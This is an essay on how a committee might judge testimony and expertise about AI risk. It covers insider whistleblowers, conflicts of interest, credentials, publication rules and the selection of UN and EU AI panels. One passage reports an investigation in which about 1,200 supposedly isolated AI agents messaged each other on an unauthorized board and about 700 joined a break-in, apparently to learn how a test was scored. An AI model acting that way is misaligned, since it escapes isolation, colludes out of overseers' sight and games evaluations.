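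The colleagues' fear is harder for the committee to interpret. It is evidence about an unreleased model if something they saw in that model made them afraid, but it is mainly evidence about whom the company hires if they were afraid before they joined. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have long presented their company as the more careful one, so it attracts people who already worry about AI. Hubinger, for example, was writing about how AI might acquire dangerous goals before he worked there. An employee who joined unconcerned and became afraid after a year of watching unreleased models would be a more informative witness.

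Hubinger's short reply also mixed a forecast with testimony. The forecast is his figure of 10%. The science writer Philip Ball complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the figure seems to come from thin air and that nobody asked how Hubinger had reached it. The complaint is fair, and an interviewer should have asked. But Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is testimony from the leader of the team that would be expected to write one. The committee can take that remark seriously even if it ignores the 10%.

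Coxon was less useful as a witness to misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility against Anthropic therefore relied partly on a prediction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring warning signs. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about their practices. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he cited the Hugging Face break-in, an example that Ball notes anybody could have given.

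Forlini saw one advantage in the lack of detail. It might encourage other employees to speak without feeling that they had to prove a case. A parliamentary committee can ask for more detail than a journalist on a deadline can. It can ask a former employee which warning she gave, when, and who else was in the room, then put her answers to the company, as the Commons committee did in October.

### Does working in the industry make people less reliable?

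The subheading of Ball's article goes further than Marcus and says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball offers a possible reason in a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He thinks the technology companies have promoted a myth of super-smart men who build things most people can't understand, and now believe it themselves. People who believe this may overestimate both the good and the harm their inventions can do. His example is Demis Hassabis, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade dismays people who develop drugs.

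The forecasting record supports only part of Ball's charge. The heads of AI companies predicted what AI would be able to do more accurately than most outsiders, so someone who had listened to the general public instead would have been badly misled. The charge is more convincing when insiders predict how AI will affect hospitals, governments or wars. Hinton's advice about radiologists is the usual cautionary example. Even there, Ball would need to show that insiders do worse than other people who know equally little about hospitals. His examples suggest only that insiders do no better, and that journalists treat them as if they did.

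### Who gains from a warning?

Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of hypocrisy over Anthropic's upcoming IPO. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. His warning could lower the value of those shares by frightening investors, or raise it by making them think AI was extraordinarily powerful. Which way his financial interest pointed therefore depends on how such warnings affect share prices.

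Many critics think warnings about AI risk help AI companies commercially. Ball suggests that alarm can become a kind of salesmanship, since a product that could wipe out civilization must be very powerful. Marcus claims that investors put in billions more each time someone shouts that AI will kill us all. Both accept that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere. But a company can still benefit from its employees' honest fears, and it can choose to put forward the employees whose honest opinions suit it.

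How much to trust a speaker with an interest in the answer depends on what she would have said if the truth were different. Suppose a company's spokesperson would call a safe model safe 99% of the time and a dangerous model safe 90% of the time. If she says a model is safe, the odds that it is safe rise by a factor of only 1.1 (99%/90%). If she says it is dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous rise by a factor of 10 (10%/1%). Her warnings are much stronger evidence than her reassurances because they go against her interest.

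Now suppose the company has found that scares attract investors, and that she would call even a safe model dangerous 8% of the time. Her warning then multiplies the odds of danger by only 10/8, or 1.25, because it no longer goes against her interest.

The warning "Our technology is powerful and we are the careful ones" is good advertising for an AI company, but "We have no plan and are not clearly on track to have one" is much less so, particularly while a senator is drafting a bill to halt the company's work. In posts reproduced by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon also claimed that executives tone down their fears for the press, which, if true, means they do not think fear is good for business.

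Amodei's agreement with Coxon is a harder case. Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would cost Anthropic a great deal. In an essay published the day before his CNN interview, Amodei wrote that the slower pace he favoured did not mean halting training or technical progress. He agreed about the danger, which required little sacrifice, but not about the ban, so his agreement is weaker evidence than it looked on television. He may still have been sincere, since a person can believe both that the danger is real and that a ban would leave less careful companies in front.

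### Donors and paid creators

People outside the companies have interests too. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused wealthy donors of being behind much of the alarm about AI. Donors do pay for a lot of the research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have received close to a billion dollars in all.

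An organization that exists to study a danger has a reason to keep finding it. But Stan adds that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies' share listings, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, mentions that Anthropic's listing was on 19 November. Some safety groups may therefore rely on donors who take the danger seriously and who get richer when AI companies do well. These interests push a group's findings in opposite directions, and an outsider can't tell from its accounts which way they will lean.

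If the committee refused to believe anyone with an interest, it would have almost nobody left to listen to. The companies sell AI, the safety groups need grants, Marcus has newsletter subscribers, and the senators want votes. As with Goldman's cancer-drug reports, an interest is a reason to check a finding but doesn't prove it wrong. The committee could ask a safety group whether it has ever published a finding that made AI look less dangerous, and a company whether it has ever delayed a product because of its own tests. It would learn more from either answer than from a list of donors or shareholders.

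The Future of Life Institute funds video creators to produce material about the dangers of AI, and AI companies pay creators to promote their products. Viewers should know who paid. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, ten creators who take money from one donor and use the same briefing should be counted as one source.

### What it costs to leave

Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right, because people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

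Former employees can be kept silent by the financial cost of speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", refused anyway, and OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. Most people would have signed because they have mortgages to pay. Silence from former staff is therefore weak evidence that they were content. The number of public resignations is also a poor measure of how many employees are frightened, because a company could have three resignations whether ten people are frightened or five hundred.

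Resigning also ends an insider's access. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon might have done more good by staying and raising his concerns within Anthropic. Perhaps he would have, if managers had listened, but the public would have learned nothing. Once he left, his knowledge began to go out of date. AI changes within months, so a former employee who testifies a year after resigning may be describing models nobody uses and rules the company has since rewritten.

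### Access without a job

Companies have begun to give outsiders some of an insider's knowledge without making them employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the testing organization. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It wants evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models, including how such tests go wrong, and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

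Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

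OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter because a report on a model's faults is much less useful once the company has replaced the model.

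Access qualifies assessors in the same way that being present qualified the former employee. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. No outsider, however distinguished, could have worked this out from news reports. Other people still have to interpret such findings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, stressed that OpenAI had switched off safeguards, left a route to the internet open, and could have stopped the agents at any time if anyone had been paying attention.

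Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If six people see something alarming in a system nobody else is allowed to examine, the public has to take their word for it, as it did with Coxon. The public relies less on their word if a second group can run the same test on the same model.

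In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. He was responding in September to Amodei's promise of such access, before Anthropic published the terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would generally bar an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

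The October terms partly address this by letting METR publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes, but they don't give METR any power to make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, because the law put them there. The social ties are harder to remedy. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of these people have worked with one another, so a stricter rule on independence would exclude some of the best qualified assessors. Governments could reduce the problem over time by training and paying their own testers.

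## When do credentials help, and when do they mislead?

A government that wants to train and pay its own testers has to choose them from people it doesn't know, and it will probably start by looking at their degrees and publications. Credentials are useful when people who know a subject are much more likely to hold them than people who don't. Even then, strictly requiring them excludes some people who know the subject well.

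### A credential as a filter

Suppose 1,000 people want to speak about AI risk, and 50 of them are competent to do so. A speaker picked at random has a 5% chance of being competent. Suppose also that 60% of the competent people and 5% of the others hold a certain credential, such as a doctorate in machine learning. That makes 30 competent holders and about 48 who are not competent. A speaker picked at random from the holders has about a 39% chance of being competent.

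The filter makes choosing a competent person almost eight times as likely. But it excludes 20 of the 50 competent people, and most people who pass still aren't competent.

Now suppose the field moves on to new methods, and many of the people who master them never take the degree. If only 30% of the competent people hold it and nothing else changes, the figures get worse:

| | 60% of the competent hold it | 30% of the competent hold it |
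|---|---|---|
| Chance that a holder is competent | 39% | 24% |
| Chance that a non-holder is competent | 2% | 4% |
| Competent people whom the filter excludes | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Even in the second case, a holder is about six times as likely to be competent as a non-holder, so a clerk who knows nothing else about two applicants should prefer the holder. But a clerk who always does so will reject most of the competent people. A credential can be good evidence of competence while its absence is only weak evidence against a person whose work the clerk could read.

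Many of the people excluded for lacking credentials are the ones who learned the new methods, so a panel of only credential holders may agree because none of its members has seen the latest evidence.

### Why credentials lag in AI

A student who began a six-year doctorate in AI in autumn 2020 started two years before ChatGPT appeared. Some of what she learned, such as statistics and how to design an experiment, will be useful for decades, but hardly anyone still uses the models she first studied. A virologist's doctorate goes out of date more slowly, because the viruses she studied aren't replaced by new ones every few months.

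Publishing a paper is quicker than earning a degree but still slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore post much of their work on preprint sites, blogs and forums. Some who expect human-level AI within a couple of years don't want to spend time writing papers.

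Some research stays inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A company researcher's publication list therefore partly reflects what her employer approved, and it may leave out the work that matters most to a committee studying risk.

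### Contributors without degrees, and prize-winners who were wrong

Several influential people in AI lack the usual degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor university, but much of the field of AI alignment grew out of his writing. Chris Olah, who has no university degree, led research at Google and OpenAI on what happens inside neural networks, then co-founded Anthropic. Alec Radford had a bachelor's degree but no doctorate when he was the lead author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model.

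These careers show that a rule requiring a doctorate would exclude important people, but not how many. Anyone who looks for successful people without doctorates will find some, and in the worked example the 20 excluded experts are scattered among more than 900 other people. Experienced colleagues could also watch Olah and Radford work every day, an advantage that the self-taught researcher in the invented inquiry may lack.

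People with the best credentials have sometimes been plainly wrong. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs and later won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. LeCun erred in the opposite direction when he said in a January 2022 interview that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

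Both men were speaking about their own subject, so they weren't trespassing. Their mistakes don't make their prizes worthless as evidence. If a credential's holders are competent 39% of the time, they will make many errors, and even competent people make mistakes.

### Farmers and patients

Sociologists have studied two groups who had knowledge but no formal credentials. One was sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. The government stopped farmers from moving or selling their sheep, and its scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. They were relying on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills are largely acid peat, where caesium stays available to the grass and so to the sheep. Some farms remained under restrictions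 until 2012.

Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they knew many things the scientists needed to know. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers knew this grass was scarce and they would need it later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

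The farmers couldn't measure caesium, and they didn't know from experience how it behaves in peat. But they knew about sheep and grazing, and the ministry would have designed better experiments if it had asked them. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients may be in a similar position, because she can't judge the model but knows when staff ignore its advice.

Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how AIDS activists in the United States with no scientific training, many of them ill, taught themselves virology, immunology and statistics so that they could argue with the researchers testing new drugs. They objected to giving dying people placebos and to trials that admitted only patients who had taken no other medicine. They pointed out that desperate patients were sharing their pills or secretly taking other drugs, so the strict rules weren't keeping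 the data clean. Some statisticians agreed with them, and by the early 1990s activists had voting seats on the committees that planned federal trials.

Learning the science took time, education and confidence, so most of the leading activists on drug trials were white, middle-class men. They also grew apart from activists who hadn't learned the vocabulary. Even with their expertise, they could be wrong. They had campaigned for faster approval of drugs, but by 1994 some were asking regulators to slow down because doctors had too little evidence about which drugs worked.

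One of the worst errors by a credentialed expert came in the same epidemic. Peter Duesberg, a professor at Berkeley and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. He was an expert on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs, so a committee that checked only his qualifications would have had good reason to call him. South Africa's president put him on an advisory panel in 2000, while the government was delaying the use of antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Anyone applying Elizabeth Anderson's checks would have caught the error, because Duesberg kept repeating claims that other scientists had refuted, and nearly all of them disagreed with him.

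### Who draws the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the ways scientists describe science to keep rivals out and win authority or money. His main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, who called science practical and based on experiment when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and pure when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, and each helped set science apart from the rival he had in mind.

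Boundary-work is common in arguments about AI. People who say that AI safety researchers can't code draw the line at programming, while safety researchers who reply that ordinary AI researchers don't understand safety draw it at knowledge of safety. People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that many people in the field talk as if it covered mainly catastrophes caused by future systems. Someone who studies biased hiring software would count as an AI safety researcher, with a claim to be heard, under the simple definition but not the narrower one.

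Calling something boundary-work doesn't show that the boundary is in the wrong place. Astronomers are right to exclude astrologers, even though they do it partly to protect their own standing.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a different wrong, which she calls testimonial injustice. It occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. In one of Fricker's examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of killing her partner, but her partner's father dismisses her suspicion as a woman's intuition.

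Fricker doesn't count an honest mistake as a testimonial injustice, so a busy clerk who reads the applications from people with doctorates first may miss the best witness without committing one. Credentialism is a testimonial injustice when it comes from prejudice against people without degrees. Fricker was mainly concerned with people who receive too little credibility, but José Medina has argued that giving someone too much also matters, because listeners compare speakers with each other. With only five seats, undeserved trust in a prize-winner can keep another applicant from being heard.

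### Home-made credentials

Communities that distrust official credentials still have to decide whom to listen to, so they develop credentials of their own. AI safety developed largely outside universities, and many of its researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working professionally on AI alignment isn't enough, according to Transformer. MATS, a training programme, is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet.

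*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways in which the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer can also earn a reputation through each of them, by collecting votes on a forum, building a forecasting record, publishing with a respected researcher or winning an essay prize. These achievements impress people inside the community more than people outside it. Members then carry the community's ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organizations, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research.

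In one LessWrong discussion, a user wrote that the people worth deferring to are those with relevant industry experience or academic qualifications, and others heavily downvoted the comment. Someone replied that LeCun and Stuart Russell both have impeccable qualifications but completely disagree about AI risk, so at least one impeccably qualified person must be badly wrong. This user argued that it would be better to judge what people say. The first user answered that few people have time to do that, and that the others would still take their own medical problems to a doctor. Both were right about different situations, since readers should judge an argument themselves if they can follow it but otherwise need some other guide.

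The discussion then turned to karma, the score that users get from other people's votes. One user said that people who defend concerns about AI risk do better on the forum than people who dismiss them. Another pointed to a post that offered a bet against people who expected powerful AI soon, which had received more than three times as many votes as anything else that day. That post counts against the idea that dissenters always lose, though one popular post doesn't show that the forum is unbiased. Votes from users with high karma also count for more. As with degrees, people who already have standing therefore have the most influence over who gets it next.

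Insularity can lead researchers to repeat earlier work and earlier mistakes. In Transformer's article, academic language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inside of AI models keep reinventing existing methods because they don't take part in mainstream conferences. A group of critics fears that researchers studying AI scheming will repeat the errors of scientists in the 1970s who wanted to believe that apes could use language and read too much into what the apes did.

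*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes judging claims instead of the people who make them, so unknown and famous authors would face the same checks. It sets out a code of eight principles with a scoring system, under which a safety claim needs stronger evidence if the consequences of its being false would be worse. Researchers would have to test their claims against hostile conditions, state the remaining uncertainty and get independent verification. They could choose from four levels of disclosure where full openness would be dangerous or reveal commercial secrets.

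In a pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie scored the papers alone, so the finding has not been independently verified. Scores under the code could also become another credential that researchers learn to collect. Navaie expects this and includes seven measures against gaming.

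### When papers become cheap

Many people treat publications as a sign of understanding. That works only if writing a paper is much harder for someone who doesn't understand the subject, and AI has made writing one much easier for everyone. Suppose that, with AI's help, 90% of the competent people in the worked example and 50% of the others can show three papers. Fewer than 9% of the people with three papers would then be competent. A credential can mislead by excluding many of the right people, as an outdated degree does, or by being so easy to get from a chatbot that it excludes almost nobody.

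A correct proof used to be strong evidence that its author understood it, but it no longer is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to compute approximate solutions. Computers have checked some of the proofs, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had understood any of them.

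Computer checking also helps people without credentials. If a stranger's proof passes a reliable checker, mathematicians can accept the theorem without knowing who the stranger is. No such checker exists for the claim that an AI system will escape human control, so the author's understanding still matters a great deal in arguments about AI risk.

The preprint site arXiv has been overwhelmed by submissions, which rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls a stopgap while the site works out better rules. Gault (2026) of 404 Media reports that nobody may have more than three submissions active at once. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint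 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, though the total might have been higher without the limit.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, but someone who works alone can't. Avasthi (2026) objects that the site is limiting how much science enters the record to what its volunteer moderators have time to handle. That is a real drawback, but two papers a month is generous for anyone who wants to understand what they publish.

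An earlier change may matter more to outsiders. Until January 2026, a new author could qualify with just an academic email address. Now, Gault reports, every new author needs an endorsement from an existing one. The new rule favours people who already know an existing author.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to test authors' understanding directly. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five papers, and each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be visible and human. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk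 alone. Submissions still rose to 1,665, from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow welcomes the check on understanding but worries that videos will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English and may strengthen unconscious biases. If a reviewer doubts a sound proof because of its author's accent, the author suffers the wrong that Fricker describes.

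STOC has also restored authors' names to papers, after removing them in 2023, so that people stand behind their work. This allows reputation to influence reviewers again. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the younger man's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's. All of them read the same paper, so a name can change how experts judge evidence even when they are able to assess it themselves.

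Hiring committees face the same problem. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) explains why the evidence they usually rely on has become less informative. Colleagues are too quick to count papers. Authors now disclose how they used AI, but they will word these disclosures carefully once their jobs depend on them. Referees have long written the most flattering letters they could without lying, and many now seem to let AI write them.

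Fortnow supports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those later works, perhaps by asking for a blackboard talk. The different limits make sense if older papers are better evidence of understanding, but they favour people who were already publishing before then.

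Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says many European hiring committees already ask applicants to attach three papers, so candidates gain nothing from a fourth. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, went further and recommended that departments give credit for turning an AI's proof into mathematics people can read.

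### When attention is scarce

The number of papers is also the best argument for credentials, because a committee that tried to judge every submission on its merits would soon lack the time to read any of them properly.

Suppose the clerk takes an hour to study each applicant's work, and passes 80% of competent people and 10% of the others. In the first version of the worked example, studying all the credential-holders would take about 78 hours and yield 24 competent people, or about one every three hours. Studying everyone else would take more than 900 hours and yield 16, or one every 58 hours. Even after the field has moved on and most of the competent people lack the credential, the clerk finds a competent person every five hours among the holders and every 33 hours among the rest.

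A busy clerk should start with credentials, even if they are out of date. But someone who wants more than a few competent people, or who suspects that the holders all share a blind spot, has to look beyond credentials. The clerk could set aside a fifth of the time for applicants without them, starting with those a trusted specialist recommends. Choosing a few more at random would give people without connections a chance and show how much filtering by credentials misses.

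Credentials are harder to fake than text. A chatbot can write a convincing essay about viruses in a minute, but it can't give its user ten years of laboratory experience. Many credentials also bring some accountability, since a doctor can lose her licence for reckless advice, while an anonymous blogger has nothing comparable to lose. Transformer adds that slow training and peer review help scientists earn the trust of most American adults, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of that inherited trust when they built their own institutions.

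### Testing people directly

A work sample is a piece of the work itself. Psychologists who study hiring have long found that work samples predict job performance better than years of education do. In a 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlations at 0.54 for work samples and 0.10 for years of education. Sackett and colleagues recalculated many of these figures in 2022 and lowered the one for work samples to 0.33, below the 0.42 for structured interviews. The self-taught safety researcher could provide a good sample by repeating her experiment on a model she hasn't seen before, while someone watches. A blog post she wrote at home is weaker evidence than it was three years ago, because nobody can tell how much of it she understood.

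Questioning tests that understanding. An applicant who let AI do the thinking will struggle to say why she chose one test over another, or what result would have changed her mind. It takes only half an hour, but the questioner has to know enough to recognize a bad answer, and fluent speakers have an advantage. A committee also can't learn from it whether the applicant is right, since Duesberg could have answered questions about retroviruses at length. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct such interviews, and expects departments would be uneasy about it.

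Applicants can demonstrate their judgment through recorded forecasts without a degree, the right accent or connections. If an applicant wrote down two years ago what AI would be able to do by now, anyone can check the predictions, and nobody can change them afterward. But the committee would have to wait years for new applicants to build a record, and even a good record is little evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction. An applicant may also have submitted an AI system's predictions as her own, since these systems are now very good at ordinary forecasts.

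None of these tests suits the former employee in the invented inquiry, because she would be there as a witness to events.

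## How do official bodies choose whose expertise to hear?

The clerk in the invented inquiry could spend an hour on each applicant's work, but the United Nations had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places on its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It asked each of them for a form and a CV of no more than three pages. Bodies that choose on this scale need written rules. The rules for AI panels differ most on how to treat people with an interest in the panel's conclusions.

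### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. His choices must reflect outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Governments can nominate candidates, but he only has to give their nominations "due consideration".

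The UN defined expertise broadly. Its *Open Call for Candidates* lists AI safety and alignment along with robotics, agriculture, misinformation, ethics and international law. The invented virologist could have applied if she used AI in her research. So could the self-taught safety researcher, since the call doesn't mention degrees. But members are unpaid, which suits a salaried professor better than someone who lives on short-term grants.

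Applications came from more than 140 countries, and the 40 members are 19 women and 21 men, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. If only one applicant in ten was well qualified, the Secretary-General had about 260 good candidates, more than six for each place. He could then balance regions and genders without appointing anyone weak. Balance is harder in a narrow field. If only five applicants knew how to test a model for deception, and all five were American, the limit on nationalities would exclude at least three of them.

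The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities among the panel's 40 members. Eight members are from African countries, whereas the Delphi study of AI risks had only two participants in Africa. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, but the UN lists only two as Americans, so nationality is a rough guide to where people work. Most of the panel's members are computer scientists, and none of the short biographies mentions viruses or nuclear weapons, so the panel would probably not satisfy Cantrill, who wants specialists on every route to catastrophe.

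In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States voted against the appointments, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank. Ukraine couldn't vote against him alone, because the Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list as a whole and, in practice, could only accept or reject it.

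Governments had argued earlier about how much influence to keep. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a bigger part in nominating experts, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. On the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments set the rules of procedure and approve the summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and has to write its own rules. This suits a field that changes within months much better, but it leaves a lot of discretion to the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

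On the day of the vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Five months later, a disclaimer in the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) described the content as a "broad consensus" and added that nobody expected each member to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from the disclaimer who disagreed or about what.

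### Company staff and donors

Candidates for the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their independence, but having one doesn't exclude them. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, presumably Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

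Some groups had wanted stricter rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a panel of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council through which companies could advise them. The Global Digital Justice Forum also wanted the panel to exclude industry-backed people but consult them, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.

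Disclosure helps outsiders only if they can read it. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them.

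Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also objected that the report gave far more attention to the most advanced AI and to catastrophe, which some of the panel's best-known members study, than to harms already under way. The panel hadn't explained how it ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the members had judged catastrophe more important. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea of a panel.

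In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors fund so much AI safety research that a panel that includes safety researchers could hardly avoid some ties of this kind. Even so, the panel should have told the public about them before a newspaper did.

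### The European Union's panel

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts helps officials enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can warn them about new dangers. Its advice could cost a company a lot of money, so the European Commission (2025) required candidates to be independent of every provider of AI systems. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, explains that they can't work for a provider or have a contract with one when they apply or during their term.

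All four company employees on the UN panel would fail this test. The former employee in the invented inquiry might fail it too, if she had signed a confidentiality agreement and the Commission counted that as a contract. But a researcher living on a grant from a philanthropist with shares in Anthropic would apparently pass, because the philanthropist isn't a provider. Contracts are a good basis for a rule because they are easy to check, but they reveal only some of the interests that might influence a person. The rule also means nobody on the panel works daily with a company's unreleased models.

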